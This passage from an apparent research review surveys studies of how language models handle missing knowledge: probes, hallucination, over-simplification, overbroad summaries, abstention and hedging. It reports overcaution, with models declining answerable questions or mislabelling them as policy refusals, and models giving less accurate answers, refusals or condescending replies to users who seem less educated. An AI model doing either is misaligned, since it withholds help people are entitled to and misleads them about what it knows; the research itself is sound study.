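On trivia, the probes did better than the models' stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.64. But in five of the six models, a classifier given only the question text did slightly better than the probe. The trivia probes may therefore be partly detecting how hard a question looks, rather than whether the particular model can answer it. On the other factual topics, the probes usually did better than the text classifier, which is better evidence of a signal specific to the model.

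Some of the models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed for an answer, and those questions had especially low scores. But wrong answers could also score high. Among Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne's birth year, which was 1882. Ferrando and colleagues had also found a feature in a small Gemma chat model, separate from those for familiar names, that distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

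Thinking makes it harder to predict early on whether a model will answer correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on mathematics problems. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the model's accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the signal may remain in a form that a simple probe misses. If this also holds for factual questions, a probe used before thinking begins could miss some of the facts that thinking helps a model recall.

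### Familiar subjects, wrong answers

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that recognizing a subject differs from knowing the answer. Brzezinka asked each of four Polish models, with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters, who or what 504 subjects were. A third of the subjects were famous, a third were real but obscure, and a third were invented.

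Simple measures of activation concentration separated famous from invented subjects with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every model. They separated famous from obscure real subjects equally well, so odd-looking names alone don't explain the result. The accuracy of the answers depended much more on model size. The smallest model got all five answers fully correct for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the larger models, in order of size, did so for 2, 10 and 19. Under more lenient marking, the four counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smallest model's activations clearly marked the famous athletes as familiar, yet it often credited them with invented achievements.

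For answers about famous athletes, no measure reliably separated right from wrong. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations for known and unknown questions overlap. They left out the ambiguous cases when fine-tuning models to abstain.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, attribute some errors to associations the model has learned. Models associate Barack Obama with Chicago, which helps them say where he studied but can also lead them to name it as his birthplace. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They counted an error as driven by an association if the block changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer.

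Probes distinguished association-driven errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 to 0.93 for other errors. Part of this difference follows from the definition of association-driven errors, which selects errors that resemble correct answers, but other measurements of the activations also showed that these errors overlap with correct answers. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer, which also fits this account.

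It might seem to follow that a moderately familiar subject is riskier than a wholly unknown one. Cheang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B don't support this as a general rule:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Association-driven error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model was wrong far more often about the least popular subjects, but the share of its errors that are hard to detect rose with popularity, from about 1% to 29%. These prompts were unfinished sentences, so the model had little opportunity to decline to answer.

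Whether familiarity raises the risk of a false answer depends on how often a model declines to answer questions about unknown names. Suppose it gives false answers to 40 of every 100 questions about moderately familiar subjects, and that whenever it answers a question about an unknown name, it is wrong. If it declines 95 of every 100 questions about unknown names, a false answer is eight times as likely for the moderately familiar subjects. If it declines only 10, a false answer is more than twice as likely for the unknown names.

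Real models vary about as widely. In one test from *HalluLens* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B treated invented subjects as real only 2.3% of the time, while two Mistral models did so 76% and 78% of the time. Brzezinka's models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, a third of which concerned invented people. Models like these do worst when a name is wholly unknown to them.

The Karpathy example suggests that if a model usually declines to answer questions about unknown names, partly familiar subjects could be more dangerous, but it is a single case. Ferrando and colleagues discarded subjects that a model knew only a little about, and Brzezinka compared famous names with very obscure ones. A direct test would take models that often abstain and measure their false answers and abstentions across the whole range of familiarity. It would also need longer answers, because most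 of these experiments used short questions about one named subject, and a broad topic can combine familiar names with many facts that a model cannot recall.

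## When answers are simpler than the subject

An answer can contain no false statements and still leave out much of the subject. Missing knowledge is only one of several reasons models simplify.

### Four kinds of simplification

Suppose someone asks how many people died in the 1918 flu pandemic. Published estimates include 50 million and more than 100 million, and a good short answer would give both. The table gives example wordings of four simpler answers.

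| Kind of simplification | Possible answer | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser answer | "At least tens of millions." | The figures |
| Omitted qualification | "It killed 50 million to over 100 million people." | The fact that these are estimates |
| Overbroad generalization | "Flu pandemics kill tens of millions of people." | The limit to one pandemic (later ones killed far fewer) |
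| One account where several exist | "An estimated 50 million." | The higher estimate |

A coarser answer at least shows the reader that some detail is missing. The other three look complete, so the reader has little reason to check further.

### Right year, wrong day

In December 2023, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, 2024) asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so the model got the year right each time but added a false day and month. By contrast, the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday had nothing useful in common.

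Yona and colleagues built a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England for one person's birthplace. When models answered normally, accepting the less detailed answers barely raised their scores, because they seldom gave such answers. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what they had in common. For Bils, that would be "1958". This method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for rare subjects. They conclude that models often have some knowledge of rare subjects, but in less detail.

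Some of that gain may come from guessing, since a person's name alone can suggest a country. A correct answer of "England" is weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact than a correct answer of "Westcliff-on-Sea".

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) tested whether newer open models give coarser answers without being told to. They asked four models for the dates and places of birth and death of prominent people. The table gives accuracy on the dates.

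| Model | No instruction | Told to give less detail when unsure | Answers cut to the year | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 13.8% | 87.1% (cut to the century) | 56.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 39.3% | 74.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 62.3% | 84.0% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 56.9% | 83.3% | 62.6% |

Many of the wrong dates had the right year, and an instruction to be less specific changed little. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the test counts a full date as wrong when its reference gives only a year. Cutting the answer can therefore replace a full date that the reference can't confirm with a year that is marked correct.

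Accuracy alone would favor a model that always named the century, so Ellinger and Groh also scored how much each answer narrows down the date. For a correct answer covering a period of w years, the score is:

log(1,000/w) / log(365,000)

A full date (w = 1/365) earns 1 point, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer loses 1 point, and an abstention earns 0. A model that is confident of the year but doubtful about the day does best to give only the year, as with partial credit for a correct season.

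For fine-tuning, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and found the most specific value that at least 16 shared. They trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if there was none. Scores on dates rose for all four models. But on other kinds of question, the fine-tuned Gemma model often gave a wrong answer where the original had abstained. This happened in 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the original model won.

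In these tests, models that knew only part of an answer usually gave false details rather than a vague answer. That fits the prediction that right-or-wrong grading produces too few coarse answers, but it doesn't confirm that grading is the cause. Yona and colleagues suggest that models may favor formats that are common in their training text, such as full dates. The largest model that Ellinger and Groh tested has 31 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may do better.

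### Trading detail for reliability

A longer answer mixes high-confidence and low-confidence claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes "selective abstraction", which replaces only the uncertain claims with less specific ones. The model writes an answer, splits it into single claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies, and then reassembles the text.

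A model might be 60% confident that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, 75% confident in "July 1897", 88% in "1897" and 97% in "the 1890s". If it gave the most specific answer that met a confidence threshold, it would write "1897" at a threshold of 85% and "the 1890s" at 95%.

To measure lost detail, Goren and colleagues estimate how far a claim narrows the possibilities. If N things of the same type exist and n of them fit the claim, its information is:

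1 − log(n)/log(N)

Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information.

The researchers tested five models on biographies and on questions about other subjects, counting a claim as an error if Wikipedia contradicted it or didn't support it. They compared selective abstraction with deleting the uncertain claims, and averaged each method's error rate over the range of retained detail that both covered. Abstraction lowered this average by 21% on biographies and 13% on the other questions. When the researchers instead told the models to match their level of detail to their certainty, error rates were 12 and 10 percentage points higher than with abstraction at the same level of retained detail.

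The amount of detail lost varies a great deal. An answer by gpt-oss-120b about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak initially had an error rate of 26%. A 90% threshold reduced this to 14% and kept 83% of the detail, while a 98% threshold reduced it to 6% and kept 47%. A fatality rate of "at least 20%" became "double-digit".

A biography of the film director George Cukor by the smaller gpt-oss-20b started with a much higher error rate, 70%. At a threshold of 75%, the error rate fell to 38%, and a false birth date in August 1899 became "the 1890s", which is correct. But the text still placed Cukor's death in 1993, ten years late, because the method cannot catch an error that the model is confident about. At 98%, the error rate was 17%, but only 18% of the detail was left, and the biography's last statement was that Cukor "was an older adult" at the end of his life.

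Coarsening claims one at a time can also mislead. An answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 charity campaign, originally listed $115 million raised in eight weeks and another $2.8 million raised later. The version with a 90% threshold kept only the $2.8 million, so a reader would greatly underestimate the total.

Language models acting as judges preferred the abstracted answer in 58 of 100 comparisons and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For answers from GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, the judges preferred the original in 12 of 20 comparisons and the abstracted version in 3. A model that makes fewer errors gains less from giving up detail. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) reports a similar trade-off on short factual questions, where less specific claims were more accurate.

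### One account out of several

Sources sometimes disagree about a fact, and a model may give only one version. *Blind Men and the Elephant* introduced ElephantBench in August 2026, a benchmark of 1,094 questions about such disagreements. Its developers started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, looked for pages that contradicted each other, and had a model write questions about the contradictions. They kept a question only if independent sources supported both accounts and human reviewers approved it. Many of the questions overlap because they come from 402 separate disagreements.

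An answer is complete if it gives every verified account and no wrong one. It is partial if it gives only some of the accounts and no wrong one, and failed if it gives none or includes a wrong one. Completeness is the share of complete answers among all complete and partial answers. The table gives results for eight of the 32 models.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
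| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 64.1% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 53.0% | 24.5% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.9% | 58.6% | 29.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% | 8.8% |

The best models almost always recalled at least one account but missed the other about half the time. A preference for short answers is unlikely to explain this, because the prompt allowed three sentences, which is plenty for two dates, and included an instruction to state every value the models recalled from reputable sources.

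The pattern depends partly on how many documents support each account, which the researchers counted in a public web collection. Complete answers were about 15 percentage points more frequent when support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher. More support for the common account mainly turned failed answers into partial ones. These results are consistent with the common account displacing the rarer one, as in knowledge overshadowing, but also with the models never having stored the rarer one.

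Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 points, which suggests that it had stored many of the accounts it otherwise left out. In a few cases, reasoning had the opposite effect. Without reasoning, the small Qwen3.5 4B gave both August 4 and August 5, 1962, as reported dates of Marilyn Monroe's death. When it reasoned first, it gave only August 5 and added that no reputable source reports another date, although it had evidently stored August 4 as well.

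Some partial answers may be better than complete ones. The benchmark accepts both August 26 and August 27, 1910, as Mother Teresa's birth date, but she was baptized on August 27. A model that gave only the correct date, August 26, would get partial credit. Another question is about the prison sentence of the designers Domenico Dolce and Stefano Gabbana. One source reports a year and eight months in jail, and the other a suspended sentence of 20 months. These are the same sentence, but the first source omits that it was suspended. The completeness scores therefore count some sensible omissions as lost knowledge.

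### Broader claims than the source makes

Missing knowledge is a much weaker explanation when the model is given the relevant text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened results by dropping a quantity or restriction so that a finding seems to cover a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

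One trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. That sentence left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a claim about safety that was not in the trial's stated conclusion.

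The table gives the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and the summaries of them.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

After the 20% rate in the original texts is subtracted, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had overgeneralization rates of 26% to 73%, depending on the prompt. Most models overgeneralized more when asked for accuracy. Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, so summarizing with a language model doesn't have to cause the problem.

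Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize articles for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, which means such conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common. If 30% of the human summaries had one, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, which suggests that a summary can be short without being too broad.

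The measure is strict enough to count a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim, although many readers would take this as ordinary summarizing. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether claims went beyond the source, not whether the broader claims were justified.

They suggest that the cause may be preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward the answers that human raters like. Raters may prefer a confident, broad statement to a heavily qualified one. This is plausible, and it would explain why models from different developers differ so much, but the study did not test it. A model might also lack the background knowledge needed to identify which qualifications matter. But missing knowledge can't explain the error about the 26 weeks, which were in the text the model was given.

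*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) later examined how readers and models interpret such statements. It used 18 research findings, each written in three ways. One was a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The others used the past tense or a hedge such as "might". The raters were 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, each of which gave 50 sets of responses.

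On a five-point scale of how widely a generic statement applies, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher. The models also rated generic statements as more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek. But the gap between the models and laypeople on how widely a finding applied was larger for past-tense statements than for generic ones, so the models seem to rate findings as widely applicable whether or not the wording is generic.

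Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, and 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. One of its responses included the explanation that hedging can make a finding harder for non-experts to interpret. This points to another possible reason for simplifying, although a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of what caused its choice. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", although it rated generics as more widely applicable than ChatGPT-5 did, so interpreting generics broadly doesn't always lead a model to use them.

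### Answers adapted to a presumed reader

A model may simplify an answer because of who seems to be asking, just as a teacher explains gravity more simply to a child than to a physics student. This can be helpful if the answer stays correct. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found that the simplified answer is sometimes incorrect.

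Researchers gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the user. Of these questions, 817 covered common misconceptions and 1,000 covered school science. On the misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the user appeared less educated than when there was no biography. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude and small or absent for the other two. The largest drops were for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers of English.

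Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one reply, it said the terminology seemed outside the user's "life experiences in your small village". Claude answered some of these questions correctly for other users, so it knew the answers to those. A reader who saw only the refusal might well have thought Claude didn't know the answer.

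Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may have taught models to give less accurate answers to users who seem unlikely to notice, or to avoid answering these users so as not to mislead them. Imitation is another possibility, since some of Claude's replies mimicked the user's English in an exaggerated way. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies, mostly written by a language model, relied on stereotypes and may have exaggerated the effect. The models date from 2024, and few people include a biography when they ask a science question. The multiple-choice test also measured only whether a model chose the right option, so it can't show whether the model would have given a simpler explanation.

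### How to isolate ignorance as the cause

None of these studies varied a model's knowledge while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this by training copies of a small model on invented medical trials. The sentence stating a trial's main limitation could be missing from one copy's training text and appear once, ten times or a hundred times in the others. All the copies would then get the same post-training and the same open question, with the same intended reader and length limit.

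If ignorance causes the omission, the copies should mention the limitation more often as its coverage increases, and nearly always when the prompt includes the missing sentence. Suppose a copy omits the limitation from 70% of its answers, and from 40% when the sentence is in the prompt. Missing knowledge could then explain at most about 30 of the 70 points, and probably fewer, because the sentence also draws attention to the limitation. Changing the described reader or the length limit would show how much of the remaining 40 points comes from those causes, and comparing copies before and after preference training would test whether that training contributes.

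Researchers can't retrain commercial models in this way, but they can ask about what an answer leaves out. After a model gives one date for Marilyn Monroe's death, a tester could open a new conversation and ask whether any source reports August 4. The tester would need to ask about false dates as well, since a model that agrees to every suggestion would also accept August 4. If the model accepts August 4 and reliably rejects the false dates, it has probably stored the second account. The test can't rule out that the model failed to recall that account when it first answered.

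## When models hedge, decline or avoid the question

Language models decline more questions about rare subjects than about common ones, so when a model answers a question about an obscure disease with "I'm not familiar with that term", it has often learned little about the disease. But some models also decline questions they could answer, and most wrong answers come with no warning.

### Rare, common and invented subjects

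*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests what models do when they cannot know the answer, using more than 62,000 made-up terms and names for things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names to produce diseases such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and events such as the "Delta Air train crash", and kept only combinations that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any reply that supplies information about one of these invented things is an error.

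Jung and Gonen compared eight models' replies about invented things with their replies about real ones. Rare things appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, and common things at least 500 times. The researchers calculated how often each model declined to answer each type of question, separately for technical terms and for named things such as events. The rates for invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare things, but only 0.31 with those for common things. Models therefore seem to treat rare subjects much like subjects they have never encountered.

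The correlation is between rates, not individual replies, so it can't show that any particular abstention came from ignorance. The models that declined most often on invented subjects also tended to decline more often on common ones. Many abstentions on common subjects had another cause. The model accepted that the subject existed but replied that it had no date or location, which is sensible if the question asks where a branch of chemistry took place.

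The wording of the question also affects how often models answer when they should abstain. Six models supplied information about invented things 16.2% of the time when asked whether the things existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. A model can apparently detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer a question that assumes the thing exists. Larger models are not consistently better at abstaining, as *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found.

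A reply that declines to answer can still contain false information. Jung and Gonen found false statements in 11 of the 64 such replies they read. When asked where the Delta Air train crash took place, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described an invented collision at Los Angeles International Airport.

### Separating "I don't know" from "I won't answer"

In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models label each reply as an answer, an "I don't know" or a policy refusal. Of their 1,080 test questions, 867 have an answer, such as where Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor (Chicago). The other 213 have none. Some are about invented things, such as a mural in the "Alderport civic hall". Others leave out necessary information. For example, one question is about who was the lead editor of a catalogue that credits two editors without identifying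 the lead.

An "I don't know" is useful when a question has no answer but may be needless when it has one, so Meng and colleagues calculate two rates:

useful abstention = "I don't know" replies to unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

needless abstention = "I don't know" replies to answerable questions / all answerable questions

Policy refusals count toward neither rate. A model's overall score, called reliability, is the share of all questions that it answered correctly or usefully abstained from. Qwen3-8B gave 297 correct answers and 213 useful abstentions, so its reliability was 510/1,080, or 47.2%. The table gives results for six of the nine models tested, all of them open.

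| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Useful abstention | Needless abstention | Policy refusals (all questions) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.3% | 92.5% | 5.7% | 0% | 57.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.2% | 93.9% | 3.6% | 0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3% | 100% | 36.0% | 0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.7% | 80.8% | 32.9% | 0% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4% | 11.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 35.5% |
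| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.2% | 46.5% | 12.5% | 67.1% | 15.7% |

Qwen3-8B abstained on 312 questions that had answers, and these made up 59% of all its abstentions. For Mistral Small, the share was about 13%. Qwen3-8B would look ideal in a test that included only unanswerable questions, because such a test can't measure this kind of abstention.

The label "needless", though, is based on the question, regardless of whether the model knows the answer. If Qwen3-8B had never learned the answers to those 312 questions, its abstentions correctly indicated that it didn't know them. To find out, researchers would have to make it answer the same questions and count how many it got right.

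Qwen2.5-1.5B labeled two thirds of its replies as policy refusals, although the prompt reserved that label for genuine restrictions. When Meng and colleagues asked it only for a short answer or its best guess, it answered about 29% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 8%, so it had been refusing many questions it could answer. The model is very small and probably misused the label rather than following a rule.

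The prompt can also change how often a model abstains. A shorter prompt raised Llama 3 8B's useful abstention from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 41% to 37%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so it was able to abstain more often than it did under the standard prompt.

High rates of useful abstention may also overstate how well models recognize what they don't know. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the wording of the questions. Given a random answerable question and a random unanswerable one, it would correctly pick out the unanswerable one 98% of the time. A model could therefore abstain because a question sounds like a made-up test item, without assessing whether it can answer.

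Models also avoid some questions even when they aren't missing any facts. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examined how models replied to opinions from a Reddit forum for unpopular views. When models avoided taking a position, they often discussed only the least controversial part of the post or turned to the user's feelings. For example, models responded to a complaint about political hypocrisy by saying that online discussions can become heated.

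### Similar knowledge, different replies

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen subjects from Wikidata. Each overview had to include three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children.

Software first identified the replies in which the model declined to answer. It then compared the other replies with the subject's Wikipedia description to check whether the model had described roughly the right thing. A reply that passed could still get the three facts wrong. The table gives results for six models, and some of the figures are calculated from the published rates.

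| Model | Matched the description | Did not match | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22.2% | 21.8% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0% | 6.6% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.5% | 3.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.1% | 21.5% | 0.4% |

Llama and Gemma matched the description equally often and got about the same share of individual facts wrong (52%), so they seem to have had similar knowledge. But Gemma gave almost twice as many mismatched descriptions because it rarely declined. Someone who judged the models by how often they declined would conclude that Llama had much less knowledge.

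The two models may not have exactly equal knowledge. If Llama could have described some of the subjects it declined, it had more knowledge than Gemma. The software also sorts some replies incorrectly, and it agreed with human judgment only 79% of the time.

GPT-oss-20B, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini each declined about half of the questions, but probably not for the same reasons. When GPT-oss-20B answered, half of its descriptions failed to match, so it evidently had little information about many of the subjects. Only 8% of GPT-5-mini's descriptions failed to match. Either it was very good at identifying the subjects it would get wrong, or it declined many that it could have described.

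Some evidence suggests that GPT-5-mini was too cautious. GPT-4.1-mini, an older small model from the same company, almost never declined and matched the description 78% of the time. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess on SimpleQA, its accuracy rose by nearly 6 percentage points. Robertson and colleagues count refusals, deflections and failures to recognize a subject together, so some of Claude's replies could reflect caution about private individuals. The questions asked for details such as people's children.

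### What a hedge indicates

Hedges should help users decide which answers to check. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how well hedges do this when nobody asks the model for its confidence. They put 142 factual questions to five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each question had a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, one complete question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and the incomplete version asked which tribe "this chief" led.

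Two of the researchers each scored about half of the 1,420 replies, and both scored a shared sample to check their agreement. They counted an answer as hedged if it included wording such as "I think" or "might", but not if it was softened only with "likely" or "generally". The table excludes replies that gave no answer, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Wording | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
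|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

Hedged answers were more likely to be wrong, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. A user who checked only the hedged answers would have found 128 errors and missed 390.

The AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance. Someone shown a random wrong answer and a random right one would pick out the wrong one from the wording about 56% of the time, if they guessed whenever the two sounded equally certain.

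These figures may somewhat understate how useful hedging is, because readers can also take "likely" as a warning. The models were prompted to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging, and none of them were commercial.

When the key detail was missing from a question, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they answered, and their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or what the model had assumed.

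Asking for clarification is a sensible response to an incomplete question, but both scorers initially marked many such requests as wrong answers. Their close agreement with each other hid the problem. Sadi and colleagues later reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

They also report that models got 57.4% of "specialist" questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones. However, 34 of the 64 specialist questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. People often repeat misconceptions, so a model may get these questions wrong because it has read the false version many times, rather than because its training data contained little on the topic. Most of the other specialist questions are about clinical medicine.

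Fourteen questions were also defective because they referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, and the models got almost all of them wrong. Removing these questions left a gap of about 26 points between specialist and general questions, so they don't explain the gap. But the comparison still mixes rare knowledge with misconceptions.

Hedges may be so loosely connected to errors partly because models learn them as a matter of style. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, which rarely hedges. The models almost never expressed uncertainty, even about impossible events such as those involving time machines. The test used only ten questions for these models, and none of the models had gone through preference training, so it is better evidence about pretraining than about chat assistants. But *Internal, Verbalised,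 and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' hedges did not reliably match their internal confidence.

### Uncertainty that long answers leave out

A single warning about a long answer doesn't help much if the reader can't tell which details it covers. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models express uncertainty about the right details. They asked ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each question listed the details to include, such as a film's director, running time and awards.

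The researchers also asked about each detail separately, five times. If all five answers were wrong, they counted the detail as unknown to that model. In the prompts, the researchers told the models to express any uncertainty.

Despite this instruction, no model marked more than 6.0% of its unknown details as uncertain in long answers. GPT-4 reached that rate, while Llama 3 70B marked only 0.8%, or one in 125. When asked for one detail at a time, the models still marked at most 5.4%, so answer length was not the main problem.

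When the models expressed uncertainty in long answers, it was often about details that the test counted as known. Only 8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's expressions of uncertainty concerned unknown details, compared with 58% for Qwen2 7B, the highest figure. But the test counts a detail as known if just one of the model's five answers was right. A model that is right one time in five has good reason to hedge, so the test probably makes hedges look more misplaced than they were. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

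*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much of the same team, distinguishes between vague and specific expressions of uncertainty. A biography might include "I am not sure about her early life" and then give a false date of birth. The disclaimer is true, but the reader can't tell whether it applies to the date. Writing "I do not know when she was born" instead of the false date identifies the missing fact.

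Researchers told two small models to express uncertainty when writing biographies, but many of the disclaimers were vague. Mistral 7B's false claims fell only from 27.9 to 22.3 per biography. Further training made the disclaimers more specific and reduced false claims to 6.5, although correct claims also fell, from 17.7 to 12.3.

### Should a model hedge or decline?

Declining to answer prevents errors, but it can also withhold many correct answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model whose confidence was well calibrated overall but separated right from wrong answers only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71. Its initial error rate was 25%, so it would answer 750 of 1,000 questions correctly. To reduce the error rate to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 390 of those correct answers, or 52%. With an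 AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%.

Yona and colleagues recommend that models hedge uncertain answers. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 are correct. If it abstains on all of them, the user loses the 60 correct answers, whereas hedging gives the user all 100 along with a reason to check them. The hedge should reflect how consistent the model's answers are, so "I'm not sure" would mean that the model might well give a different answer if asked again.

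A model that hedges still needs a good internal signal to decide which answers to hedge. Mistakes in that decision are less harmful, though, because a user can still use a correct answer that was hedged unnecessarily. Errors that the model makes confidently and consistently would remain, and Yona and colleagues accept that only better knowledge can fix those.

Hedging every answer would not solve the problem. A model that is right 60% of the time and adds "I'm 60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help the user choose which answers to check. Users may also find constant hedging tiresome or take it as a sign of incompetence. Yona and colleagues suggest marking only the doubtful part of a reply, such as one date.

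People who rated biographies for the *LoGU* study similarly found the trained model's answers most helpful when training aimed for about 20% of claims to express uncertainty. When it aimed for 60%, the answers were less helpful and less fluent.

Yona and colleagues warn that training a model to decline questions about rare facts often makes it evasive about common ones too. Declining may still be best when a user might act on a guess, such as a drug dose, without checking it. The model can then at least direct the user to a reliable source, as Robertson and colleagues recommend.

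## How evaluations measure confidence where knowledge is thin

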